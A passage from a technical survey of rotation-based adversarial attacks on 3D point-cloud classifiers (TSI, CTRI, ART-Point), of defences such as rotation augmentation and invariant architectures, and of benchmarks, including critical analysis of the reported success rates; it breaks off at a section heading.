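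Each attack used 2,000 objects, of which PointNet classified roughly 1,800 correctly beforehand. The success rates reported below therefore have a standard error of about one percentage point or less.

Rotations about the vertical axis make up only a small part of SO(3). A uniformly random rotation leaves an object's vertical axis within 30° of upright only about 7% of the time, so nearly every rotation an attacker might pick is unlike anything in the training data. *3DeformRS* (2022) shows that the benefit of training with rotations about the vertical is specific to that axis. PointNet classified most ModelNet40 objects correctly at any angle about the vertical, but it lost its advantage over other networks when rotations about a second axis were added.

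### How TSI searches

The TSI (Thompson Sampling Isometry) attack uses Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown success rates. Here the options are ranges of rotation angles.

1. It divides the range from −180° to 180° into four equal parts for each of the three Euler angles. This gives 4³ = 64 cells, each 90° wide in every angle.
2. It gives every cell k a Beta distribution with parameters α_k and β_k, which describes a belief about how often rotations from that cell fool the network. Both parameters start at 1, so every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.
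3. For each try, it draws one random number from each cell's distribution and picks the cell with the highest number.
4. It draws three angles uniformly from that cell, rotates the object, and reads off the network's predicted class.
5. If the class is wrong, α_k goes up by 1. If it is right, β_k goes up by 1.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 up to S times for the object and then moves on to the next one. It can stop early after a success.

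A cell's estimated success rate is α_k/(α_k + β_k). After nine successes and one failure, a cell has α = 10 and β = 2, so the estimate is 0.83. The number drawn for an untried cell would still be higher than the number drawn for this one one time in six, so the search mostly uses angles that have worked before but continues to try others.

The algorithm sets the parameters to 1 only once, before the first object, and carries them over from one object to the next. By the thousandth object, they strongly favor angles that fool the network on most objects. The first rotation tried on a new object is therefore purely random only near the start of a run.

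The 64 cells also contain only 32 different sets of rotations, because the angles (θ_x, θ_y, θ_z) and (θ_x + 180°, 180° − θ_y, θ_z + 180°) produce the same rotation matrix. The search therefore has to explore each set twice, which wastes a few tries but does no other harm.

### One rotation is usually enough

The table gives attack success rates on ModelNet40 as percentages. The third column is calculated from the first and gives the success rate that two tries would have if each succeeded independently at the one-try rate.

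| Network | 1 try | 2 tries | 2 tries, if independent | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 92.69 | 96.92 | 99.47 | 98.28 |
| PointNet++ | 83.74 | 91.31 | 97.36 | 95.66 |
| DGCNN | 79.57 | 89.81 | 95.83 | 97.33 |
| RS-CNN | 85.68 | 94.19 | 97.95 | 96.81 |

The first column is more informative than the last, which Zhao and colleagues emphasise. Every rate in the last column is above 95%, but a single rotation already fools PointNet on 92.7% of objects, so nine more tries can add at most 7.3 percentage points. On the ShapeNet objects, one try succeeds on 74% to 83% and ten tries on 93% to 98%.

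Tests with random rotations give a rough estimate of how much of the one-try success comes from what the sampler learned on earlier objects. PointNet's accuracy falls from 85.9% under z/z to 19.6% under z/SO(3), so a random rotation must turn at least 77% of its correct answers into errors. For DGCNN, *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) lists 33.8% under z/SO(3), and the same calculation gives at least 63%.

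With a single try, TSI exceeds both lower bounds by about 16 points. Some of that gap probably comes from the learning, and some may come from differences between the trained networks or from true values that are higher than the bounds. Whatever the cause of the gap, most of the attack's effect requires no search.

### Some objects resist

The first try fools the four networks on 80% to 93% of objects, but the second works on only 47% to 59% of the objects where the first failed. If every object were equally easy to fool, two tries would fool PointNet on 99.5% of them. The observed figure is 96.9%, and the other three networks fall short of their expected figures by 4 to 6 points.

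The objects that remain after the second try are even harder to attack. Between the second and tenth tries, the share of objects that PointNet has classified correctly on every try falls from 3.1% to 1.7%, a success rate for the attack of about 7% per try. These comparisons are approximate because the columns may come from separate runs in which the sampler learned slightly different things, but such differences are far too small to explain the drop from 93% to 7%.

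So the objects differ a lot in how easily a rotation fools the network. Some resistant objects may look much the same from many directions. Others may belong to a class that the network tends to assign to anything in an odd pose. If PointNet called most tipped objects "plant", it would be right about tipped plants, but that would not mean it recognises them. The published rates combine all 40 classes, so they are not enough to separate these explanations.

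### CTRI adds a deformation

CTRI stands for Combined Targeted Restricted Isometry. It is a white-box attack. First it runs TSI for up to 50 tries, and if one of them succeeds, it stops there. Otherwise it takes the rotation that gave the correct class the lowest probability and uses it as the starting value of a 3×3 matrix A. It also picks a target class t, namely the class with the second-highest score. It then changes the nine entries of A in small gradient steps to reduce

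$$\sigma(A^{\top}A-I)+\lambda\,g_t(PA^{\top}),\qquad g_t(P)=\max\Big\{-\kappa,\ \max_{j\ne t}Z(P)_j-Z(P)_t\Big\}.$$

Z(P) is the list of class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. The term g_t is positive while any other class scores higher than the target. In the experiments κ was 0, so g_t falls to zero once the target's score matches the highest score among the other classes. The weight λ was 0.001, the step size was 0.0005, and the attack stops as soon as the network misclassifies the input or after K steps.

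The first term penalises changes of shape. The function σ is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of a matrix, and for this matrix it has a simple meaning:

$$\sigma(A^{\top}A-I)=\sup_{x\neq 0}\left|\frac{\|Ax\|^2}{\|x\|^2}-1\right|.$$

The penalty is the largest relative change that A makes to the squared length of any vector. It is zero for a rotation or a reflection. If A makes an object 10% longer in one direction and does not change the others, squared lengths in that direction grow by a factor of 1.21, so the penalty is 0.21. A penalty of δ means that A stretches some direction by a factor of √(1 + δ) or squeezes it by a factor of √(1 − δ). Zhao and colleagues took the idea from compressed sensing, a field that reconstructs signals from few measurements and uses matrices that nearly preserve lengths.

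Because the matrix A can be any invertible matrix, CTRI is an isometry attack only when it stops at the TSI stage. With angles from the full ±180° range, it reached these success rates (%) on ModelNet40.

| Network | K = 7 | K = 50 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 99.44 | 99.66 | 100.00 |
| PointNet++ | 97.93 | 98.11 | 98.88 |
| DGCNN | 97.99 | 98.28 | 99.45 |
| RS-CNN | 98.21 | 98.38 | 99.33 |

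Almost all of these successes are pure rotations, so over the full range of angles CTRI adds little to TSI except extra tries. With K = 1,000, the average penalty for PointNet is 0.002 over all successful attacks and 0.331 over those with any deformation, which implies that only about 0.6% of the successes involved deformation. The same calculation gives about 3.5% for PointNet++, the highest of the four classifiers.

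### The result at ±2.81°

This pattern reverses when the attacker can use only small angles. Zhao and colleagues narrowed the range of the three angles and attacked PointNet on ModelNet40, allowing up to 100 tries in the TSI stage and up to 1,000 gradient steps. Success rates are in per cent.

| Range of each angle | TSI (rotation only) | CTRI | Mean penalty in CTRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±90° | 99.3 | 100.0 | 0.001 |
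| ±45° | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.001 |
| ±22.5° | 98.2 | 99.9 | 0.003 |
| ±11.25° | 69.5 | 99.8 | 0.037 |
| ±5.63° | 18.0 | 98.2 | 0.178 |
| ±2.81° | 5.5 | 95.5 | 0.287 |

In the last row, rotation alone (the TSI column) fooled PointNet on 5.5% of objects, or roughly 100 out of 1,800. The abstract describes this row as "a successful attack rate over 95% even within an imperceptible rotation range", but the remaining 90 percentage points come from CTRI, which also deforms the shape. A reader of the abstract could easily conclude that a tiny rotation is enough to fool PointNet on 95% of objects.

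The mean penalty of 0.287, which includes the successes with no deformation, corresponds to a stretch of about 13% (√1.287 ≈ 1.13) or a squeeze of about 16% (√0.713 ≈ 0.84) in the most affected direction. Among deformed objects alone, the mean penalty is 0.356, equivalent to a stretch of about 16% or a squeeze of about 20%. The largest penalty was 2.605. Squeezing cannot produce a penalty above 1, so A must have stretched that object by about 90%.

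Both these averages and the success rates suggest that a large majority of the successful attacks deformed the object, but the shares differ somewhat. The ratio of 0.287 to 0.356 implies 81%, whereas the two success rates suggest about 94%.

The phrase "rotation range" is also misleading because the range limits only the rotation from which CTRI starts. The penalty is zero for every rotation, so the gradient steps can turn the object further, and the algorithm has no step that brings A back inside the range. Some of the final matrices may therefore contain a larger rotation as well as a deformation. Even the starting rotation can reach nearly 5°, because it can combine three turns of 2.81° about different axes.

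The CTRI errors are still real. In one example, PointNet correctly labelled a flight of stairs with 99.9% confidence. After CTRI deformed the stairs with a penalty of about 0.20, a stretch of about 10%, PointNet labelled them a person with 72.7% confidence. This is an error because slightly stretched stairs are still stairs, but an exactly invariant network could make it too, since the action-induced distance between the two shapes is greater than zero. The 95.5% is therefore little evidence about rotation invariance.

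Zhao and colleagues read the TSI column correctly in the body of the paper and conclude that PointNet resists small rotations, but their abstract and introduction are ambiguous. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* (2026) still summarises their method as "a simple rotation", which fits TSI but not CTRI.

The distinction also matters for their suggestion that a self-driving car with slightly miscalibrated sensors could receive inputs much like their adversarial examples. A calibration error of two or three degrees would rotate the data but wouldn't stretch a cone by 13%, so the relevant figure is the 5.5%. Even that overstates the risk, because it counts an object if any of up to 100 rotations fooled the network, while a miscalibrated sensor applies one fixed rotation that wasn't chosen to fool it.

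TSI is most informative in the middle rows. Within ±22.5°, where most objects still look roughly upright, it found a harmful rotation for 98.2% of objects. The researchers also split the ±11.25° range into six parts per angle and mapped PointNet's failures, which were rarest close to zero. Small tilts like these are realistic for an object on a slope or a sensor on a moving vehicle. Searching is also likely to matter at these angles, because a typical small tilt may be harmless even if a particular one is not. The paper gives no one-try rates for these ranges, so it is unknown how much more often a search succeeds than a single try.

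### Transfer between networks

An adversarial example transfers if it was made to fool one network and also fools another. Earlier attacks on point clouds transferred poorly. Zhao and colleagues found high transfer rates for CTRI and presented them as one of its strengths. Each row of the table is a network under attack, and the last four columns show which network the examples were originally made to fool. The second column repeats the one-try TSI rate for comparison. All figures are percentages.

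| Network attacked | One try of TSI | From PointNet | From PointNet++ | From DGCNN | From RS-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 92.69 | – | 95.76 | 95.53 | 95.04 |
| PointNet++ | 83.74 | 86.61 | – | 93.34 | 92.58 |
| DGCNN | 79.57 | 80.62 | 85.68 | – | 84.59 |
| RS-CNN | 85.68 | 85.40 | 92.71 | 93.11 | – |

The transferred examples beat the one-try rate by 4.7 points on average. The researchers say that transfer should do at least as well as one random rotation, which makes the result much less impressive. An attacker with no access to the target doesn't need to develop the attack on a second network, because nearly any large tilt will work.

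Examples made on PointNet do almost no better than one try of TSI. They fool DGCNN 1.1 points more often and RS-CNN 0.3 points less often, and both differences are about the size of chance variation. PointNet is so easy to fool that the search usually stops at its first or second rotation, so it does little to select the more harmful ones. The largest gain, 9.6 points, comes from examples made on DGCNN, which one try fooled least often of the four classifiers. A rotation that fools a harder target is probably more disruptive in general.

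Zhao and colleagues attribute the strong transfer to CTRI's use of an object's global geometry, whereas older attacks depended on a few points that matter to one particular network. That may be part of the reason, but the simpler explanation is that all four networks had the same gap in their training data.

### Training PointNet on rotated objects

To test whether filling that gap would be enough, Zhao and colleagues gave each training object an arbitrary rotation with probability p. For each value of p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, they trained PointNet 15 times, picked one of the 15 networks at random, and attacked it with TSI and CTRI, using both rotations and reflections.

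With p between 0.1 and 0.3, accuracy stayed around 90% and TSI's success rate fell to around 80%. The researchers call this a relatively efficient defence, which seems generous given that most attacks still succeeded. Higher values of p reduced TSI's success further but also lowered accuracy. When every training object received a random rotation, mean accuracy fell to 69.5% and varied more between training runs. CTRI's success rate stayed high throughout, as expected, since it can also deform the object.

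The fall in accuracy to 69.5% is the experiment's most reliable result because it is an average over 15 networks. It is also consistent with the 74.7% that Hu and colleagues list for PointNet when both training and test objects have arbitrary orientations. The attack rates are weaker evidence because each comes from one network. The loss of accuracy can be smaller with other models or training methods. DGCNN scores 81.1% in the same comparison, and a PointNet trained with newer methods averages about nine points below the invariant RIConv++ in the benchmark by Chowdhury and colleagues. *ART-Point* (2022) cut the TSI attack's two-try success rate against PointNet from 96.9% to 9.7% by training on deliberately harmful rotations.

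Zhao and colleagues also proposed, but did not test, a scheme that would take less computation. Since PointNet tolerates rotations up to some small angle ε, one could train it on copies of each object turned by ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on, and rely on its tolerance in between. But rotations within 5.63° of a given one make up about a 20,000th of SO(3), so covering every orientation at that spacing would take at least 20,000 copies of each object. PointNet also doesn't fully tolerate rotations at that angle, since TSI still succeeded on 18% of objects.

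### Reflections

A reflection in a plane through the origin has the matrix

$$P = I - 2vv^{\top},$$

where v is the unit vector at right angles to the plane. TSI can search over the two angles that fix v. The main paper gives no separate success rates for them. Zhao and colleagues say only that reflections do even better than rotations "under certain settings" and leave the results to a supplement.

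One possible reason is that a reflection is never a small change. Restricting the two angles to a few degrees keeps the mirror plane nearly fixed, but the attack still mirrors the whole object. If that plane is close to horizontal, every chair ends up upside down.

Many objects, such as a chair whose left and right halves match, have a plane of mirror symmetry, and for these a reflection attack is equivalent to a rotation attack. Mirroring the chair in its plane of symmetry changes nothing, so reflecting it in any other plane gives the same result as doing both reflections in a row, which is a rotation. Reflections produce a new shape only for objects without such a plane, such as a grand piano.

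Cui, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Cloud-RAIN*, measured the effect of reflections on a different task, segmentation, in which a network labels every point in a scan as wall, floor, chair and so on. They tested PointNet, DGCNN and the newer PointMLP and PointMixer on S3DIS, a collection of scanned indoor spaces. None of the networks had trained on mirrored data. Mean accuracy fell by 2.6% to 4.9% when a room was mirrored along either horizontal axis, and by 44% to 65% when it was flipped upside down.

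Flipping all three axes at once gave almost the same losses as the vertical flip, 45% to 67%, which makes sense because the triple flip is a vertical flip plus a half-turn about the vertical axis. Losing the upright direction evidently hurts these networks a great deal, while a change in handedness alone has little effect.

In many of the errors under the vertical flip, the network labeled the ceiling as a floor. Cui and colleagues treat this as a fault in the network. That is debatable, because the flat surface at the bottom of a room is normally the floor, so the network arguably gave the right answer for the room it received. The drop of 44% to 65% therefore overstates the harm. The ModelNet40 results don't have this problem, because turning a chair upside down doesn't change its correct label.

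Reflecting rooms in random planes lowered accuracy by 46% to 67%. Training on randomly mirrored copies reduced the loss to between 2.6% for PointNet and 11.0% for PointMixer. Cui and colleagues' design had no measurable loss. It aligns the room by PCA and then uses neurons that include squared inputs, which don't change when a coordinate changes sign. They describe the invariance as guaranteed, but the neuron's formula also contains a product of two ordinary weighted sums, which generally does change, so the squared inputs alone don't guarantee invariance.

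They study reflections because a car's surroundings rarely tip over but often appear in mirror image. For example, pedestrians cross from either side, and some countries drive on the left. These cases correspond to sideways mirroring, where the loss was under 5%.

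## Attack experiments on classifiers trained or built to resist rotation

The networks that Zhao and colleagues attacked were trained only on upright objects, and nearly any large tilt fooled them. A network trained on rotated objects usually classifies a randomly tilted object correctly, so an attacker has to search for a rotation that fools it. *ART-Point*, which appeared at CVPR in 2022, tested this case with a gradient-based attack and then used the attack in training to make networks more robust. Its results show a large weakness in ordinary rotation augmentation, but its evidence for the new training method is much less reliable.

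### An attack that turns one axis at a time

The attack uses the network's gradients and changes only three rotation angles. It adjusts them to increase the loss L, which grows as the network's scores shift from the correct class towards a wrong one. TSI does not use gradients and CTRI can deform the object, so neither suited the researchers' plan to train on harmful rotations.

Turning a point (x, y, z) about the z-axis by a tiny angle δ moves it to about (x − δy, y + δx, z), because cos δ ≈ 1 and sin δ ≈ δ. So x changes at the rate −y, y changes at the rate x, and z stays the same. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network, gives the effect of each coordinate on the loss. The chain rule combines the two:

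$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi_z}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}-y_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

The formulas for the other two axes have the same form. If each point's gradient were a force pulling towards higher loss, the sum would be the total torque, or twist, about the z-axis. For example, if the gradient at the cone's rim point (0.3, 0.4, 0) is (2, 1, 0), that point contributes 0.3 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.5 to the sum, so turning it slightly in the negative direction raises the loss.

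The attack on one object then runs as follows.

1. It turns the object by three random angles.
2. It computes the three derivatives and picks the axis whose derivative is largest in absolute value.
3. It changes that angle by a fixed step of 0.01 radians (0.57°) in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the angle has left the range from −180° to 180°, it moves the angle back to the nearest end of the range.
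5. It rebuilds the rotation from the three angles, applies it to the object and returns to step 2, for ten rounds in all.

Steps 3 and 4 replace the chosen angle φ with Proj(φ + α·sign(∂L/∂φ)), where L is the loss, α is the step size, and Proj returns the angle to the allowed range. Changing one angle at a time produced a higher average loss than changing all three together.

The attack's ten steps of 0.57° add up to at most 5.7°, so it produces a random rotation plus a small correction. The published formula also treats all three axes as fixed, but the angles combine as R_x R_y R_z, where only the x rotation has a fixed axis. For example, if φ_x is 90° and φ_y is 0°, changing φ_z turns the object about the negative y-axis. The formula then gives the slope for the wrong axis, and the step may lower the loss. The misclassifications the attack finds are real, but it can easily miss others,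 so accuracy under this attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

### The gap after training on random rotations

The researchers trained PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN on randomly rotated ModelNet40 objects and compared them with networks trained with their own method. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Training | Upright | Random rotation | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
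| PointNet | random rotations | 76.7 | 74.4 | 55.6 |
| PointNet++ | random rotations | 82.3 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| DGCNN | random rotations | 87.6 | 85.7 | 65.6 |
| PointNet | harmful rotations | 85.5 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| PointNet++ | harmful rotations | 88.6 | 87.5 | 90.1 |
| DGCNN | harmful rotations | 91.3 | 90.5 | 91.5 |

In the top three rows, augmentation nearly removes the effect of random rotation, with accuracy only about two percentage points lower than on upright objects. The attack lowers accuracy by another 19 to 21 points, making wrong roughly a quarter of the answers that were right under random rotation. On the 16-class part of ShapeNet, DGCNN's accuracy falls from 90.5% to 74.4%. Because the attack starts from random rotations, its few gradient steps must cause these losses, which are far larger than chance variation on 2,468 test objects.

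If the attack used the published step size, about a quarter of the inputs PointNet classifies correctly are within 6° of an orientation it gets wrong. Random training samples tend to miss small pockets of error like these. Chowdhury and colleagues found that widened augmentation leaves only a loss of average accuracy that is about the same at every angle, but because of these pockets, that finding doesn't settle how such networks behave under attack.

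### Networks with no slope to climb

An exactly invariant network has the same loss at every orientation, so all three rotation derivatives are zero. Rounding errors may still give them a sign and make the attack turn the object, but the predicted class stays the same. Accuracy is therefore the same on upright objects, under random rotation and in the worst case, and a pure rotation attack has a success rate of zero however many rotations it tries.

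The measurements in *ART-Point* agree with this. Six of the nine invariant or equivariant models each score the same on upright, randomly rotated and attacked objects, including SFCNN at 90.1% and VN-DGCNN at 90.2%. RI-Conv (RIConv above) scores 86.5% under attack and 86.4% under random rotation, a difference of two or three objects. The largest difference is 0.3 points, for a network that represents points as quaternions. It also scores higher under attack, so these differences look like noise.

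Some of the figures may not come from new attacks, though. VN-DGCNN's 90.2% matches the score that Hu and colleagues list for SO(3)/SO(3). SFCNN's perfect tie is also surprising, because this network samples each object on a fixed spherical lattice. Most rotations don't map such a lattice onto itself, so the design alone doesn't guarantee identical results.

In *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Park and Park (2026) separately tested networks on a different task, labeling the parts of an object. They rotated objects arbitrarily and then searched for the rotation that made each network most confident. Two Vector Neurons networks scored 0.794 and 0.774, on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the true parts. These scores stayed the same to three decimal places after both the rotation and the search. PointNet++, an unconstrained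 network, fell from 0.847 to 0.352 on the rotated objects.

### Breaking the symmetry of an equivariant network

The most direct comparison uses one set of trained weights with and without exact invariance. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (Michaeli, Maron and Soudry, 2026) adds a signal p to the coordinates of a Vector Neurons network during training. The network's layers would still be equivariant if p rotated with the object, but p stays fixed. The network's output can therefore depend on the object's orientation, which makes training easier. Training normally reduces the signal's strength λ to zero by the end, so the finished network is invariant again.

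A short calculation bounds the damage while the signal is on. Let f(x, λp) be the network's output for object x. After a rotation g, the network computes f(gx, λp), whereas an equivariant output would be g·f(x, λp) = f(gx, λgp). The two inputs differ only by λ(p − gp), whose length is at most 2λ‖p‖. If each of L layers can magnify a difference by at most a factor M, then

$$\|f(gx,\lambda p)-g\cdot f(x,\lambda p)\|\le 2\lambda M^{L}\|p\|.$$

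The bound goes to zero as λ does, but it can be very loose because of the factor M^L, which is 32 with five layers and M = 2.

For the attack, Michaeli and colleagues trained a VN-PointNet without reducing λ and evaluated it with and without the fixed signal. Their adversary draws a number of random rotations for each object and keeps the worst. Under standard testing, the signal made little difference or helped slightly. Under attack, the model was consistently more robust without the signal, and the gap grew as the adversary drew more rotations. The weights were the same in both evaluations, so the fixed signal is the only plausible cause of the difference.

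The same paper reports a more extreme failure that requires no search for a damaging rotation. One variant of Rapidash, an equivariant network, also receives each object's orientation as input. Its accuracy on ModelNet40 fell from 88.0% on upright objects to 14.8% after a random rotation that this input did not reflect. The strictly equivariant version scored 83.7% on upright objects and 83.6% after random rotation. Equivariant layers therefore protect a classifier only if every directional input rotates with the object.

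Exact invariance also need not reduce accuracy as much as it often does. Training with the temporary signal raised VN-PointNet's accuracy from 67.5% to 79.6% on objects of 300 points, without changing the final network's invariant design.

### Training on harmful rotations

Ordinary augmentation minimises the average loss over random rotations. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst rotation of each object:

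$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(P,y)}\Big[\max_{R\in SO(3)} L(\theta,\,PR^{\top},\,y)\Big].$$

Here θ is the set of network parameters, and y is the correct class of cloud P. The maximum cannot be found in practice, so *ART-Point* uses the rotation found by its attack instead.

Training directly on the attacked objects led to overfitting, because the attack produced too narrow a set of examples. However, a rotation that made the network classify one bench as a bookshelf often worked on other benches too. The researchers therefore stored the angles found for each object in a pool for its class, and during training they gave each object a rotation from its class's pool.

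The thorough version of this method attacks the current network, retrains it for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), and repeats both steps ten times. The quicker default version attacks PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN once, puts all the rotations into the pools, and trains the target network for 200 epochs. The researchers report similar accuracy for both, but the default version solves the min-max problem only loosely because its pools never contain rotations chosen to fool the network as it changes during training.

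Under random rotation, PointNet's average accuracy rises from 74.4% to 84.3% and DGCNN's from 85.7% to 90.5%, slightly above VN-DGCNN's 90.2%. The worst-case results are weaker.

### Scores that rise under attack

All three adversarially trained networks are more accurate under attack than under random rotation. PointNet's accuracy is 85.6% under attack and 84.3% under random rotation, and PointNet++'s is 90.1% and 87.5%. Both networks show the same pattern on the ShapeNet objects. Accuracy under worst-case rotations cannot exceed average accuracy over random rotations, so the attack did not find the worst case. Stopping at the random starting rotation would have caused more errors than running the full attack.

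These scores conflict with another result in the paper, in which the attack fooled the adversarially trained PointNet on 12.8% of the objects it had classified correctly. The network classified 85.5% of upright objects correctly, so it should have been right on about 74.6% of the test set both before and after the attack. To reach 85.6% under attack, it would also have to get right about three quarters of the objects it had previously misclassified. The fractions are similar for PointNet++ and DGCNN. An attack designed to cause errors is unlikely to correct so many, so the two sets of results probably come from different tests. An accuracy near 75% is more plausible for PointNet, and it would still be far above the 55.6% from random augmentation.

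The odd ordering in the table may arise because the network learns to use pose as a clue to the class. It could do this if the attack tends to tip benches one way and lamps another, so that the class pools contain different poses. Attacked test objects would carry the same clue, since the attack tips them in similar ways, but randomly rotated objects would not.

This is only a hypothesis. Corrections of up to 5.7° would barely change the random starting poses, so the pools of different classes should look much alike. The clue could be strong only if the attack moved objects further than its published settings allow, or if the attacked test objects got their rotations from the training pools.

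A comparison of attack lengths suggests that something other than the rotations' harmfulness raises accuracy. PointNet scored 74.4% after training on random rotations and 81.5% after training on rotations from a single attack step. That step turns the object by only 0.57°, which can hardly make a random rotation so much more useful for training. Two experiments that need little compute could test the idea. One would train a small classifier to guess the class from the three stored angles alone, and the other would shuffle the pools among classes before training.

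### How hard the attackers tried

*ART-Point* also claims a higher success rate than the older attacks. On standard networks, its attack fooled PointNet on 99.5% of objects, PointNet++ on 99.0% and DGCNN on 98.5%. The figures it lists for TSI and CTRI match, to the second decimal place, those Zhao and colleagues reported for low budgets (two tries for TSI and seven gradient steps for CTRI).

With ten tries instead of two, TSI came within about one to three points of the new attack. With 1,000 steps, CTRI beat the new attack on PointNet and DGCNN, though CTRI could deform the object. The matching decimals also imply that the older attacks and the new one were run on different trained copies of the networks.

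The number of tries matters more for the defended networks. TSI's 9.7% success rate against the adversarially trained PointNet was probably also measured with only two tries. An attacker with a hundred tries could do much better, but the paper doesn't test this.

A gradient attack can also get stuck at a local optimum. Park and Park studied the reverse problem, in which they rotated a tilted object to find the pose that made a frozen network most confident, hoping that this pose would be upright. Confidence had several peaks over the range of rotations. With about 300 queries per object, local methods that follow an estimated gradient recovered between 17% and 27% of the performance that the best available pose could have restored. Plain random search recovered 53%, and two more elaborate global methods recovered 55% and 57%.

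An attacker who uses gradient ascent on the loss probably faces a similar loss landscape. This hardly matters on a network trained with upright objects, because most starting orientations already cause an error. On a robust network, harmful orientations are rare, and a single short ascent can end at a local maximum that causes no error. Random search would be a simple and stronger test for the networks from *ART-Point*. If one in fifty orientations of an object causes an error, a hundred random rotations have an 87% chance of including at least one that does.

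### Copying an invariant teacher

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rotation Perturbation Robustness in Point Cloud Analysis*, tried to transfer robustness from a rotation-invariant network to an unconstrained one. The teacher is RIConv++, which represents each neighbouring point by one distance and seven angles, while the student uses ordinary coordinates. Both train together, with an extra loss term that encourages the same pattern of similarities between features within each surface patch. The term compares only a simplified, low-rank part of the features, because forcing two very different networks to match completely made the results worse. They discard the teacher after training.

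The student has no built-in invariance. The researchers tested it on random rotations of 0° to 30° and did not search for harmful ones. On ModelNet40 it scored 89.6%, compared with 88.2% for RIConv++ and 88.7% for a DGCNN trained on rotations in the same range. The abstract reports an average gain of 4.92% over rotation-robust networks, which is less impressive because the average includes a network that scored only 80.0%. On S3DIS, the collection of scanned rooms, RIConv++ had a higher overlap score than the student, 56.8% compared with 53.9%.

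In the same ModelNet40 test, a PointNet trained on upright objects still scored 65.8%, so a random rotation of this size makes it misclassify perhaps a quarter of the objects it would otherwise get right. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, up to 100 tries of TSI within ±22.5° found a harmful rotation for 98.2% of the objects that PointNet had classified correctly. The two PointNets are different trained copies, but the contrast shows that accuracy under random rotations is a poor guide to the worst case, even when the rotations are small. The student's lead over its teacher, RIConv++, is about 35 of the 2,468 test objects. If an attack fooled the student on slightly more objects than that, RIConv++ would be the better choice, because no rotation should change its answers.

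### Foundation models and arbitrary orientations

A 3D foundation model is trained on a large, mixed collection of shapes and then used for many tasks. Several such models learn to place a shape near matching images and texts in the feature space of CLIP, a model that links pictures with words. They can then perform zero-shot classification, which means classifying an object without training on its class, by choosing the class name whose text features are closest to the shape's features.

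In *RI-Mamba*, Nguyen, de Silva Edirimuni and colleagues (2026) trained five such shape encoders by the same procedure on about 123,000 objects and applied one random rotation to each test object. OmniObject3D is a collection of scanned objects in more than 200 categories. The table gives zero-shot accuracies in per cent.

| Encoder | Built-in invariance | ModelNet40, upright | ModelNet40, rotated | OmniObject3D, upright | OmniObject3D, rotated |
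|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointBERT | no | 81.1 | 25.3 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| DuoMamba | no | 80.5 | 24.8 | 32.9 | 17.0 |
| LocoTrans | yes | 73.1 | 73.0 | 21.6 | 21.4 |
| RI-Transformer | yes | 78.3 | 78.7 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| RI-Mamba | yes | 76.7 | 76.5 | 34.4 | 34.5 |

More training data alone did not reduce the accuracy PointBERT lost under attack. With 52,000 training objects, its accuracy on ModelNet40 fell from 73.2% to 16.9%. With more than twice as many, both scores were about eight points higher, so the drop was still 56 points.

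RI-Mamba's steady scores don't rule out an attack either. The model relies on PCA axes and points each one towards the side where most of the object's points lie, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge can be unstable for symmetric or nearly symmetric shapes. A rare change of pose would barely affect an average over single random rotations, so searching for rotations that fool the model on such shapes would be more revealing.

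Some foundation models are robust to rotation about only one axis. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) found that features from Uni3D, a widely used shape encoder, hardly changed when an object turned about its vertical axis. The features were not as robust to rotation about the other two axes, and the researchers limited their later experiments to rotations about the vertical axis. PointNet has the same pattern on a smaller scale.

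*MeshFM* (2026), a foundation model with about 126 million parameters, gets its robustness to rotation entirely from training on arbitrary rotations. In tests on the original shapes and five random rotations of each, it beat the competing models on both. Five rotations per shape are enough to estimate average accuracy over many shapes but reveal little about any one shape. If a model failed on a shape in one out of twenty orientations, five random rotations would all miss the failure 77% of the time.

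Canonicalization can also help a pretrained classifier without retraining it. *CANIS* (2026) uses image features to find an object's standard pose. In its tests, arbitrary rotations of ModelNet40 objects lowered the accuracy of pretrained classifiers by at least 77.88 percentage points. Turning the objects back with this method brought accuracy to within 0.85 percentage points of the original. Park and Park's confidence search was much less effective on this dataset, raising PointNet++'s accuracy from 12.5% to 34.0%. *CANIS* tested each object at only one fixed random rotation, so an attacker who searches for orientations that the pose finder handles badly might still succeed.

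The best-known rotation results for language models that answer questions about 3D scenes come from *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Ma, Sun and colleagues described an observer in a room, asked a question such as what is on the observer's right, and then turned the observer by 90°, 180° and 270° in the text. This is not an isometry attack, because the scene did not move and the correct answer changed with the viewpoint.

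GPT4Scene, the strongest of Ma and colleagues' five models, answered at least one of the four versions correctly in 55.5% of cases and all four in 0.5%. Its average accuracy over the four versions was only 18.2%. At that accuracy, four unrelated questions would yield at least one correct answer 55.2% of the time and four correct answers 0.1% of the time. Low accuracy therefore explains nearly the whole drop from 55.5% to 0.5%, which Ma and colleagues interpret as a failure to stay consistent across viewpoints. A test of rotation invariance for such a model would have to turn the scene and the described observer together, so that the correct answer stays the same.

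## Benchmarks: whether built-in invariance holds and what it costs

An attack can prove that a model is not invariant, but a failed attack proves little. Benchmarks therefore rotate many objects by set angles and measure how much a model's output changes. Chowdhury and colleagues tested ten point-cloud classifiers this way and also measured how noise and missing surfaces affected them. The Vector Neurons networks were invariant to within rounding error, and RIConv was very nearly invariant. The output of RIConv++ changed slightly, but enough to matter to an attacker. Most of these models were also more sensitive to noise than ordinary networks.

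### Ten networks and a measure of drift

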